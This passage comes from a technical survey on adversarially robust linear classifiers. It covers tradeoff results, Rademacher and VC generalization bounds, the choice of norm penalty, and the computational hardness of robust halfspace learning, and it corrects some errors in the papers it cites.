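| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When ε is below μ, the gap first grows with sample size, then shrinks to zero. The growth phase lengthens without bound as ε approaches μ. When ε is above μ, the gap grows at every sample size. Chen and colleagues prove the same pattern for many features when ε is below every nonzero $|\mu_j|$ or above all of them. Their printed limit for each feature with $|\mu_j| < \varepsilon$ is $2W\mu_j$, but it should be $W|\mu_j|$ because the robust classifier gives such a feature weight zero, not $-W$. This error does not affect the pattern.

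The gap at ε = 1.5 grows because more data teaches the robust learner to ignore this feature, which is useful on clean inputs. The learner should ignore it, since the attacker can reverse it on average. With few examples, the learner often overestimates the feature and uses it anyway, which helps on clean inputs. A follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), examines the robust model's own performance on clean inputs and finds that more data can improve it, worsen it, or make the error fall, rise and fall again.

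Chen and colleagues concluded that existing adversarial training cannot avoid the tradeoff, a much broader claim than they proved. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues objected that considering only an l-infinity budget is incomplete. For μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.05) and ε = 0.1, the gap approaches $0.05W$ with an l-infinity budget, about $0.007W$ with an l2 budget, and zero with an l1 budget.

Dobriban and colleagues questioned the choice of loss. They simulated balanced Gaussian classes with five features, each with mean 1/2, and measured a different gap, the robust error of one robustly trained classifier minus its own clean error. As the sample grew, this gap remained large with the linear loss but shrank with the hinge loss at every ε they tried. They did not prove this. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is good.

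The linear and hinge losses differ on examples that the classifier already gets right. The attack adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ to the linear loss on every example, but its effect on the average hinge loss shrinks as more examples keep a margin of at least 1 under attack. On clean inputs, dropping a feature with a positive signal always raises the average linear loss, but it need not raise the average hinge loss, because the hinge loss is zero for any margin of 1 or more.

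The choice between linear and hinge loss can change which classifier looks better. Multiplying the l-infinity solutions in the earlier table by 10 gives (10, 10, 10) for ordinary training and (10, 10, 0) for robust training. On clean inputs, the robust weights look worse on average linear loss (−8.0 versus −8.5) but better on average hinge loss (0.09 versus 0.17), which is consistent with their lower error.

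In the simulation by Dobriban and colleagues, the choice of loss should matter less as the sample grows. They prove that, for Gaussian classes and no bias, the weights with the lowest robust error also minimize the expected robust hinge loss when suitably scaled. With five equally strong features and ε below 1/2, both losses therefore weight the features equally. Both error gaps then approach the same value, about 16 percentage points at ε = 0.25.

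If ε exceeds every $|\mu_j|$ and the classifier has no bias, zero weights also minimize the expected robust hinge loss, just as they do for a training sample whose average $g$ has no entry above ε in absolute value. Zero weights have a clean hinge loss of 1. In the one-feature example with ε = 1.5, the lowest clean hinge loss any weight can achieve is 0.70, so a gap of 0.30 remains no matter how much data the learner has.

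## Does robustness on the training set carry over to new data? Bounds from 2018 on

The linear program picks the weights that do best on the training sample, so some of their robustness may not carry over to new data. In neural networks the drop can be severe. Yin and colleagues cite a network that reached about 96% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 47% on test images. For linear classifiers with bounded weights, researchers have proved since 2018 that the gap between training and test performance under attack shrinks as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. How fast it shrinks depends on which norm bounds the weights.

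### Fitting random signs

The proofs use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Give each training example a random sign $\sigma_i$, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the function in the class $\mathcal H$ whose values agree best with the signs. The complexity is the average of the best agreement:

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H) = \frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Bigl[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Bigr].$$

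A class that can follow random signs can also follow the accidents of a sample. Let $\mathcal F$ be the ordinary margins $y\langle w,x\rangle$ of all classifiers with $\|w\|_p \le W$ and no bias. By the definition of the dual norm,

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal F) = \frac Wn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\Bigr\|_{p^*}.$$

Let $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ be the worst-case margins $y\langle w,x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$ of the same classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, every $w$ within the budget satisfies

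$$\text{robust error on new data} \ \le\ \text{robust empirical risk} + 2\,\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The general theorem behind this bound requires a bounded loss, so we cap the hinge loss at 1. The capped loss equals 1 on every robust error and never exceeds the hinge loss. It also changes no faster than the margin does, so its complexity is at most that of the worst-case margins. Because the bound holds for all permitted weights at once, it covers the weights the learner chooses after seeing the data.

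### What an l-infinity attack adds

Yin and colleagues bounded the complexity of the worst-case margins from both sides. For some constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$\max\Bigl\{\mathfrak R(\mathcal F),\ c\,\frac{\varepsilon W d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}\Bigr\} \ \le\ \mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F}) \ \le\ \mathfrak R(\mathcal F) + \frac{\varepsilon W d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The factor $Wd^{1-1/p}$ is the largest l1 norm that the bound on the weights allows, attained when all weights have equal magnitude. It appears because the attack lowers margins by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which differs between classifiers. If every classifier had the same l1 norm, the attack would lower all margins by the same constant. The complexity would then not change, because a constant times random signs averages to zero.

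With 784 features, 1,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and $W = 1$, the attack term on the right is 0.003 for an l1 budget, 0.089 for an l2 budget and 2.5 for an l-infinity budget. These figures overstate the advantage of the l1 budget, because $W = 1$ allows much larger weight vectors under some norms than under others. An l-infinity budget of 1 permits a vector of 784 ones, whose l1 norm is 784. If we cut the l2 budget to 1/28 and the l-infinity budget to 1/784, the attack term is 0.003 in all three cases, and the l1 class contains the other two.

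The ordinary complexity has no explicit factor of $d$, but it can still grow with $d$ because the norm of the inputs can. If the weights have l2 norm at most $W$ and the features have a root-mean-square size of $s$, the ordinary complexity is at most $Ws\sqrt{d/n}$, and never much less, while the attack term is $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$. The attack therefore increases the complexity by a fraction of about $\varepsilon/s$ in any dimension, which is a third when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $s = 0.3$.

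For sparse inputs, the attack term can exceed the ordinary complexity. The earlier document with 100 of 50,000 possible words, coded as ones and zeros, has Euclidean length 10, so the ordinary complexity is at most $10W/\sqrt n$. At ε = 0.1 the attack term is $22W/\sqrt n$, because the attacker may also change the 49,900 features that are zero.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes, even with an l1 budget. For features between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives $\mathfrak R(\mathcal F) \le W\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$. With 784 features, $W = 10$, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the guarantee allows a generalization gap of about $83/\sqrt n$. At 1,000 examples this is 2.6, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 690,000 examples. The attack accounts for less than 3% of the allowed gap, so under an l1 budget robust learning has almost the same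 guarantee as ordinary learning.

### The proof, with one step repaired

The proof by Yin and colleagues collects the random signs into a vector and a number,

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i y_i x_i, \qquad v = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i,$$

so that

$$n\,\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F}) = \mathbb E_\sigma\Bigl[\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\langle w,u\rangle - v\|w\|_1\Bigr].$$

The next claim in the printed argument is that the best $w$ has the same signs as $u$. The argument then replaces $\|w\|_1$ with $\langle w,\mathrm{sign}(u)\rangle$, and its conclusion is that the supremum equals $W\|u - v\,\mathrm{sign}(u)\|_{p^*}$.

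This is correct when $v$ is zero or negative. When $v$ is positive, feature $j$ contributes at most $|w_j|(|u_j| - v)$. If $|u_j| < v$, this is negative for every nonzero weight, so the best weight is zero. The printed formula instead uses a weight of the wrong sign and counts a gain of $v - |u_j|$ per unit of weight. With one feature, $W = 1$, $u = 0.3$ and $v = 1$, the largest value of $0.3w - |w|$ is 0, but the formula gives 0.7. For positive $v$, the true supremum is $W$ times the dual norm of the soft-thresholded vector, with entries $\max(0, |u_j| - v)$.

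The formula is therefore only an upper bound. The theorem's upper bound still holds, but its lower bound needs another proof. Awasthi and colleagues give a two-part proof that does not use the sign-matching step.

First, reversing every $\sigma_i$ turns $u$ and $v$ into $-u$ and $-v$ and leaves the distribution of the signs unchanged. Also replacing $w$ by $-w$ shows that $\langle w,u\rangle - v\|w\|_1$ and $\langle w,u\rangle + v\|w\|_1$ have the same expected supremum. The two expressions sum to $2\langle w,u\rangle$, so their suprema sum to at least the supremum of $2\langle w,u\rangle$. Taking expectations and halving gives $\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F}) \ge \mathfrak R(\mathcal F)$.

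Second, for any given signs, the supremum is at least the average of the values at $w$ and $-w$, which is $-v\|w\|_1$. Whenever $v$ is negative, the weights with the largest l1 norm make this $|v|\,Wd^{1-1/p}$. Negative values account for half of the average of $|v|$, and by Khintchine's inequality $|\sum_i\sigma_i|$ is at least $\sqrt{n/2}$ on average. Therefore

$$\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F}) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon W d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}.$$

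So the theorem holds with $c$ = 0.35, whereas the faulty equality would have given 0.71. The same reasoning improves the upper bound, because the learner avoids any harm from a positive $v$ by choosing zero weights. The attack term therefore needs a factor of only 1/2, which reduces the three figures above to about 0.0016, 0.044 and 1.2.

The lower bound applies to the complexity of the margins, not to the number of examples a learner needs. In the l-infinity case above, with $W = 1$, the worst-case margins have complexity at least 0.88. The capped losses lie between 0 and 1, and no class of such functions can have complexity above 0.5, so the bound does not carry over to them. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) object more generally that this line of work gives no true lower bounds on data requirements. Yin and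 colleagues acknowledge that complexity and data requirements differ, but argue that in many settings the complexity matches the actual gap.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Yin and colleagues checked both predictions on MNIST with a ten-class linear classifier. They used only 1,000 training images per run to make the gap easy to see, and alternated gradient steps on the weights with exact attacks on the current images. They repeated this ten times for each attack radius and penalty, with a new sample of images each time.

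The first experiment used the robust loss plus λ times the l1 norm of the weights. The gap between training and test risk under attack fell as λ rose. This agrees with the theorem, but a large enough λ would also close the gap by forcing all weights to zero. The experiment also had no comparison with an l2 penalty, so it could not show that the l1 norm works better than another norm.

The second experiment varied the dimension, with no penalty. They produced 196-pixel images by replacing each 2 by 2 patch with one pixel whose value was the square root of the sum of the four squared values. They produced 3,136-pixel images by replacing each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of every image. At a given ε, the gap grew with the number of pixels.

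Moving four pixels of value $a/2$ by ε each in an enlarged image changes a linear score as much as moving the original pixel by 2ε. The copies contain no new information, so training on 3,136 pixels at radius ε is the same problem as training on 784 pixels at radius 2ε. Quadrupling $d$ and doubling ε are also equivalent in the theorem, because quadrupling $d$ doubles $\sqrt d$. The experiment therefore confirms that a fixed shift per pixel does more harm when the signal is spread over more pixels, but gives no separate evidence about dimension.

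### The same bound with the dimension out of sight

Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh reached a similar bound independently in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*. They replace each classifier by a transformed one whose ordinary loss equals the original's worst-case loss, then apply the usual theory to the transformed class. If the inputs have Euclidean length at most $R$, and the weights satisfy $\|w\|_2 \le M_2$ and $\|w\|_{q^*} \le M$, the complexity is at most

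$$\frac{M_2R}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\varepsilon M}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Khim and Loh concluded that attacks have a somewhat limited effect on generalization, whereas Yin and colleagues stressed an unavoidable dependence on dimension, although the mathematics is the same. Khim and Loh limit the dual norm of the weights separately, so $d$ does not appear in their bound. If the learner limits only the l2 norm, $M$ can be as large as $M_2\sqrt d$ under an l-infinity attack, and the bound then depends on $d$. Khim and Loh's classifier also includes a bias, but the printed bound has no term for it. Limiting the bias to absolute value $B$ would add at most $B/\sqrt n$.

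The bound suggests a training method, and Khim and Loh give two. The first minimizes the robust hinge loss with no budget. The second minimizes a looser bound that moves the norm outside the hinge:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,1-m_i) \;+\; \varepsilon\|w\|_{q^*}\times\bigl(\text{share of examples with worst-case margin below } 1\bigr),$$

where $m_i$ is the clean margin of example $i$. The share jumps as the weights change, so the objective is not convex. Khim and Loh get around this by fixing the share at each of the values 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, solving an ordinary penalized problem for each, and keeping the solution with the lowest objective. (Their printed version sums the losses instead of averaging them, so the penalty should also carry a factor of $n$.) Fixing the share at 1 gives the usual penalty outside the hinge, which they consider too conservative when a good robust classifier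 exists. For the hinge loss the first method is the better choice, since it needs one convex program instead of $n+1$ and uses the exact worst case.

### Other attack norms and several classes

Awasthi and colleagues extended the two-sided bound to every attack norm $q$. The attack term lies between 0.35 and 0.5 times

$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{\sqrt n}\,\max\bigl(1,\ d^{\,1-1/p-1/q}\bigr),$$

where the last factor, multiplied by $W$, is the largest value of $\|w\|_{q^*}$ within the budget. For 784 features the factor takes these values:

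| Attack norm | l1 budget | l2 budget | l-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1 | 28 | 784 |
| l2 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| l1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dependence on dimension disappears exactly when $p$ is at most $q^*$. Awasthi and colleagues therefore advise choosing $p$ between 1 and $q^*$. Against an l-infinity attack, the only such choice is $p = 1$.

They also tightened the bound on the ordinary complexity. For an l1 budget, the new bound depends on the largest root-mean-square value of any feature over the sample, while the familiar one depends on the largest single entry. In document data coded as ones and zeros, the largest entry is 1, so if no word occurs in more than 10% of the documents, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 3.

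With $K$ classes, Yin and colleagues limit each class's weight vector to $p$-norm $W$ and count the training examples whose worst-case margin against some rival is at most γ. The robust error on new data exceeds this share by at most an ordinary complexity term, a confidence term and

$$\frac{2\varepsilon W K^{3/2} d^{\,1-1/p}}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

For ten classes, an l1 budget of 1, γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, this term is 0.2, compared with 0.006 for two classes. The corresponding term from Khim and Loh grows only in proportion to $K$ and equals 0.13 here, but their training loss is larger because it lets the attacker disturb each class's score separately.

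### Counting mistakes instead of margins

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, an older measure of complexity, ignores the size of the weights. It is the largest number of points that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a bias, it is $d + 1$. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, defined a version for robust errors and proved that a norm-bounded attack leaves it at $d + 1$. They also showed that an attack can raise or lower it for other classes of functions.

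A little algebra shows why it does not rise for linear classifiers. Given any $d + 2$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, we ask whether linear classifiers can produce every pattern of robust errors on them. The vectors $y_i(x_i, 1)$ lie in $d+1$ dimensions, so some numbers $c_i$, not all zero, satisfy $\sum_i c_iy_i(x_i,1) = 0$. Hence $\sum_i c_im_i = 0$ for the margins $m_i$ of every linear classifier. We can make $\sum_i c_i \ge 0$ by reversing all the signs if necessary, so at least one $c_i$ is positive.

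Suppose a linear classifier is robustly correct exactly on the examples with $c_i > 0$. Its margins then exceed $t = \varepsilon\|w\|_{q^*}$ on those examples and are at most $t$ on the rest. This implies $\sum_i c_im_i > t\sum_i c_i \ge 0$, which contradicts the previous equation, so no linear classifier produces this pattern. The attack doesn't make the pattern possible because it enters only through $t$, which is the same for every example.

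This is compatible with the growth that Yin and colleagues found, because the two results bound the same gap in different ways. The VC bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ with or without an attacker, so with 784 features and 1,000 examples it is useless even for ordinary learning. Norm-based bounds can be much smaller when the inputs have small norms and small weights suffice. If the l2 norm of the weights is at most $W$, the attack adds a term of order $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$ to the norm-based bound, which is the VC rate multiplied by $\varepsilon W$. An attack can therefore cancel the advantage of limiting the l2 norm, but the VC guarantee still holds. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian classes, the number of examples needed rises from one to about $\sqrt d$, which is also below the VC limit of order $d$.

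### Data with room to spare

When the data are robustly separable, how well robustness carries over to new data depends on how much margin the best classifier has left after the attack. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a family of distributions, robustly separable at attack radius $r$, on which the ordinary maximum-margin classifier has an expected clean error of order $1/n$, while every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least order $d/n$. This holds for every attack norm except l1.

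Their construction relies on examples that lie very close to distance $r$ from the boundary. Fixing the position of a hyperplane in $d$ dimensions takes about $d$ points. Until the learner has seen enough of these close examples, its boundary may be slightly tilted. The tilt rarely causes errors on clean inputs, but it lets the attacker push some examples across the boundary.

The VC result also implies a lower bound of order $d/n$ for some distribution, but that distribution may be just as hard for ordinary learning. The family of distributions built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is easy for ordinary learning but hard for robust learning, and its classes do not overlap.

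If the data are separable at the larger radius $r + \gamma$, the error bound need not depend explicitly on the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected robust error at radius $r$ is at most of order $\Delta^2/(\gamma^2n)$, where Δ is the diameter of the data. Ignoring constants, reaching 1% robust error with 50,000 features requires 5 million examples in the hard case, while 40,000 are enough if the data are separable at the larger radius and Δ/γ = 20. The dimension may still affect the bound through Δ, because two images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can be up to 28 apart in Euclidean distance.

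The norm-based bound gives a similar result for l-infinity attacks. Suppose a classifier without bias separates the data at radius $r + \gamma$. An attacker with radius $r$ leaves every example at least $\gamma$ from the boundary, so an l1 budget of $1/\gamma$ is enough for zero robust hinge loss. The gap is at most of order $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, apart from a factor of $\sqrt{\ln d}$. This falls more slowly in $n$ than the bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but under both bounds the number of examples needed for a fixed error grows like $1/\gamma^2$. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the necessary budget grows without limit and the guarantee disappears, which is consistent with their lower bound.

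### Which norm to limit

The advice to limit the dual norm of the attack considers only the attack term. The budget must also be large enough to admit a good classifier, and the ordinary complexity depends on the norm too. Consider two classifiers whose weights both have l1 norm 1. One uses a single feature, and the other uses 784 features equally. With 1,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and a root-mean-square value of 0.3 for each feature, the smallest budgets that admit them give these upper bounds, written as ordinary complexity plus attack term:

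| Budget norm | $W$ for one feature | Complexity | $W$ for 784 equal weights | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 0.036 + 0.002 | 1 | 0.036 + 0.002 |
| l2 | 1 | 0.27 + 0.04 | 1/28 | 0.009 + 0.002 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 7.4 + 1.2 | 1/784 | 0.009 + 0.002 |

The l1 budget gives a far better bound when the classifier relies on one feature. If all features matter equally, the attack term is the same for every norm, and the l1 budget gives the largest total bound. The l1 norm, which is the dual of l-infinity, is therefore a good choice when the best robust classifier relies on few features.

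Upper bounds like these may be loose, so comparing actual errors is more informative. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for the clean and robust errors that become exact as $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio. The inputs have independent Gaussian features, and a hidden linear rule, possibly with noise, sets the labels. The learner minimizes the robust loss plus λ times $\sum_j|w_j|^r$, which is an l1 penalty when $r = 1$ and a squared l2 penalty when $r = 2$. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues tuned λ separately for each $r$, which avoids comparing equal budgets under different norms. They plotted the theoretical curves alongside simulations with 1,000 features.

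Against l-infinity attacks, the l1 penalty had a lower robust error than the l2 penalty when ε was large and there were few examples relative to features. Otherwise, the l2 penalty could be as good or better. With as many examples as features, the best $r$ moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as ε increased, so some $r$ between 1 and 2 beat both penalties at intermediate ε. The advice to use the dual norm therefore holds for strong attacks and scarce data, but following it at every ε would reduce robustness somewhat.

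To explain the advantage of the l1 penalty, Vilucchio and colleagues split the robust error into the clean error and a boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until the attacker moves them. With very few examples, the boundary error approaches zero only for $r = 1$, likely because the l1 penalty favors sparse weights. The spread of the scores is proportional to $\|w\|_2$ and the attack's effect to $\|w\|_1$, so the attack does more damage when the ratio $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$ is large. For $k$ equal nonzero weights, this ratio is $\sqrt k$, so it is smaller when fewer weights are nonzero.

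But even the l1-penalized classifier is of little use in that extreme. Its clean error approaches 50% as the number of examples per feature goes to zero, so a vanishing boundary error only means that the classifier does no worse than random guessing. Their comparison of penalties uses ε = 0.2 in rescaled units, which is $\sqrt d$ times the shift per feature. With 1,000 features of standard deviation 1, each feature shifts by about 0.006. A classifier with random Gaussian weights would have a robust error of about 56% at this ε.

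The dual-norm rule also extends to attackers who can move some combinations of features farther than others. Vilucchio and colleagues measured a shift $\delta$ by $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma\delta}$, where $\Sigma$ is a positive definite matrix. Penalizing the weights with $\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives the dual norm, produced the lowest robust error of the penalties they compared, and its lead grew with ε.

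In practice the learner can choose the norm by testing. The robust error of a linear classifier is easy to compute exactly on held-out examples, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far this measured error is likely to be from the true one. Suppose we train ten classifiers with different norms and budgets and test them on 1,000 examples not used in training. With 95% probability, none of the ten has a true robust error more than 5.2 percentage points above its measured one. This guarantee doesn't depend on the dimension or the size of the weights.

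## Minimizing hinge loss is not minimizing errors: complexity results from 2019 on

Generalization bounds are useful only if the training loss is low. The worst-case hinge loss is at least 1 on every robust error, so the linear program minimizes an upper bound on the robust error. If some linear classifier is robustly correct on every training example and the budget is large enough, this upper bound reaches zero and the program finds such a classifier. On other data, the classifier with the lowest loss can get most examples wrong even though another linear classifier gets nearly all of them right. Work since 2019 has established how much computing time it takes to do better, and when a different loss helps.

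### Robustly separable data

For robustly separable data, we can drop the budget and the slack variables and look for any weights that satisfy

$$y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \ \ge\ 1 \quad\text{for all } i.$$

Splitting $w$ into $u - v$ turns this into a linear program, as before. Every solution has robust error zero on the training set, and any classifier with robust error zero becomes a solution if we scale up its weights enough.

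Among the solutions, the one with the smallest l1 norm leaves the largest extra margin, as in El Ghaoui's program for the largest separable cubes. In the two-point example at ε = 0.3, that solution is (10, 20), so when the l1 norm is capped at $W$, the program reaches zero loss only if $W$ is at least 30.

Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, asked which other attacks allow efficient training on robustly separable data. Their attacker may replace $x$ with any point in a set $U(x)$. Training is efficient if $U(x)$ has an efficient separation oracle, a procedure that takes a point $z$ and either confirms that $z$ is in the set or returns a hyperplane that separates $z$ from the set. For the l-infinity cube, the oracle only has to check whether any coordinate of $z$ differs from that of $x$ by more than ε.

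The proof starts with candidate weights $w$ and uses the oracle to search each $U(x_i)$ for a point $z$ that $w$ misclassifies. If no such point exists, $w$ is a solution. Otherwise, every robust separator $w'$ must satisfy $y_i\langle w', z\rangle > 0$, which $w$ does not. This inequality rules out half the weight space, including $w$. The ellipsoid method repeats such cuts until it reaches a solution, and the number of cuts grows polynomially with the number of features and the number of bits needed to encode the problem.

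The set $U(x)$ need not be convex. If a linear score is positive on every point of a set, it is also positive on every weighted average of those points, so we can replace $U(x)$ with its convex hull. This extends the result to attacks such as rotating or shifting an image, if the hull has an efficient oracle.

Montasser and colleagues also proved a near-converse. An efficient algorithm for computing the robust error of a given linear classifier on a given example can be used to build an approximate separation oracle for $U(x)$. So if no such oracle exists, even measuring robustness is intractable. Linearity also matters. They cite a 2019 proof that training classifiers based on quadratic polynomials against l-infinity attacks is intractable even on robustly separable data, under a standard complexity assumption.

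### One outlier

Without separability, a single example can mislead the linear program. Suppose there is one feature and no bias, with ε = 0.1 and $W = 1$. Nine examples have $yx = 0.5$, and the tenth has $yx = -10$, perhaps because of a wrong label. Any positive weight is robustly correct on the nine and wrong on the tenth, for a robust error of 0.1. Its robust risk is

$$0.9\,(1 - 0.4w) + 0.1\,(1 + 10.1w) = 1 + 0.65w,$$

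which is higher than the risk of 1 at $w = 0$. For a negative weight $w = -a$, the risk is

$$0.9\,(1 + 0.6a) + 0.1\max(0,\ 1 - 9.9a).$$

This is lowest at $a = 1/9.9$, where it is about 0.955. The program therefore returns $w \approx -0.101$, which is robustly correct only on the outlier and has a robust error of 0.9.

The hinge loss depends on how far the outlier lies from the boundary, while the robust error does not. If the tenth example has $yx = -R$, the optimal weight is positive for $R$ below 3.5, zero for $R$ between 3.5 and 5.5, and negative for larger $R$. Without an attacker, the weight changes sign at $R = 4.5$, so the hinge loss causes the problem, not robust training. More data does not necessarily help. With 999 examples at 0.5 and one at −700, the linear program's solution has a robust error of 99.9%, while the best possible is 0.1%.

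Limiting the size of the inputs limits the damage. If we clip the feature to lie between −1 and 1, the program returns $w = 1$, with a robust error of 0.1. More generally, suppose that all features lie between $-B$ and $B$, and that some classifier is robustly correct at the larger radius $\varepsilon + s$ on all but a share $\rho$ of the training examples. With an l1 budget of $1/s$, the program can scale this classifier to have zero loss on those examples and a loss of at most $1 + (B + \varepsilon)/s$ on the rest. The program's robust error at radius ε is then at most

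$$\rho\left(1 + \frac{B + \varepsilon}{s}\right).$$

For $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = s = 0.1$, the factor is 12, so if some classifier is robust at radius 0.2 on 99% of the examples, the program returns one that is robust at radius 0.1 on at least 88%.

### The cost of finding a nearly best classifier

Complexity theorists call a linear classifier a halfspace because it labels half of the input space +1. A learner is proper if it always outputs a halfspace. Finding the halfspace with the lowest robust error is intractable in general, so researchers study how much time a proper learner needs to find an approximate answer.

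Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, relax the problem in two ways. They compare the learner with the best halfspace at radius ε but test it at a slightly smaller radius, and they allow its error to be larger by a constant factor:

$$\text{robust error at radius } (1-\nu)\varepsilon \ \le\ (1+\delta)\,\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon + \tau,$$

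where $\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon$ is the lowest robust error of any halfspace at radius ε. They scale the inputs so that their norm, measured in the attack norm, is at most 1. The radius ε is therefore relative to the size of the inputs.

For l2 attacks, the answer was already known from *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019). That paper gives a learner with a factor of 1.01 that needs on the order of $1/(\tau^2\varepsilon^2)$ examples. The 2020 paper gives a simpler algorithm that works for every attack norm $q$ from 2 to infinity. With ν and δ fixed at small constants, the results are:

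| Attack norm | Running time of the algorithm | Limit for proper learners | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed $q$, $2 \le q < \infty$ | $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in $d/\tau$ | exponent of 2 must be nearly $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| l-infinity | $d^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in $1/\tau$ | exponent of $d$ must grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis |

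Both assumptions concern 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The Gap version extends this to algorithms that find only an approximate answer. Both are unproven but widely used in complexity theory.

The algorithm relies on an online learner, which sees one example at a time and updates its weights after each mistake. If some halfspace is robustly correct on every example at radius ε, the online learner makes at most $M$ mistakes at radius $(1-\nu)\varepsilon$, no matter how long the sequence is. To handle data on which no halfspace is always right, Diakonikolas and colleagues feed it a short list of examples chosen by guessing:

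1. Start with an empty list.
2. Run the online learner on the list and find all training examples on which its current weights are not robustly correct.
3. If there are none, return the weights. Otherwise, toss a coin and either return the weights or add one of these examples, picked at random, to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at most $M + 1$ times.

A run succeeds if it never adds an example that the best halfspace gets wrong and does not stop too early. As long as the current error is more than $1 + \delta$ times the best error, each round avoids both failures with probability at least δ/4. A run therefore succeeds with probability at least $(\delta/4)^{M+1}$, so the algorithm does enough runs to expect a success and keeps the best result. With δ = 0.1 and $M = 10$, this takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ runs.

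### Why l-infinity attacks are harder

The running time is exponential in the number of mistakes $M$, which depends on the attack norm. For finite $q$, the best known online learner makes on the order of $(q-1)/(\nu^2\varepsilon^2)$ mistakes, regardless of the number of features $d$. For l-infinity, the number is on the order of $\log d/(\nu^2\varepsilon^2)$, so the running time grows as a power of $d$, with an exponent of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

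A guessing game shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose each of $d$ features is +1 or −1, and the label always equals one particular feature, unknown to the learner. An opponent can choose each input so that half of the remaining candidate features are +1 and half are −1, then announce the label that makes the learner wrong. Each round rules out only half of the candidates, so the learner makes about $\log_2 d$ mistakes. Every input has l-infinity norm 1, whatever the value of $d$.

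With an l2 attack, the inputs must have Euclidean length at most 1, so at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ features of any input can be as large as ε. At ε = 0.1, that is 100 features. A feature smaller than ε can't be a robust classifier on its own, so the opponent can never have more than 100 candidates. For other finite $q$, the limit is $(1/\varepsilon)^q$.

This game explains the logarithm in the mistake bound, and Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that no proper learner can avoid it under the Gap hypothesis. Specifically, there is a constant ν > 0 for which no proper learner can guarantee an error within a factor of 1.5 of the best in time $f(1/\varepsilon)\,d^{\,o(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in $1/\tau$, for any function $f$. The same holds for any constant factor below 2.

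If we ignore the constants in the exponents, the factors for 784 features at ε = 0.5 are $2^4 = 16$ for l2 and $784^4$, or about $4\times10^{11}$, for l-infinity. At ε = 0.1 they are about $10^{30}$ and $10^{289}$. The true exponents also contain $1/\nu^2$, which is 100 for ν = 0.1, so neither algorithm is practical at small radii.

The linear program runs in polynomial time, so under the Gap hypothesis no rule for choosing its budget can guarantee an error within a factor of 1.5 on all data. This is consistent with the factor of $1 + (B+\varepsilon)/s$ derived above, which grows as the spare radius shrinks. The lower bound applies to the hardest distributions, proper learners and small ν. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether learning is faster if the learner only has to be robust at, say, a tenth of the radius.

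### Random label noise

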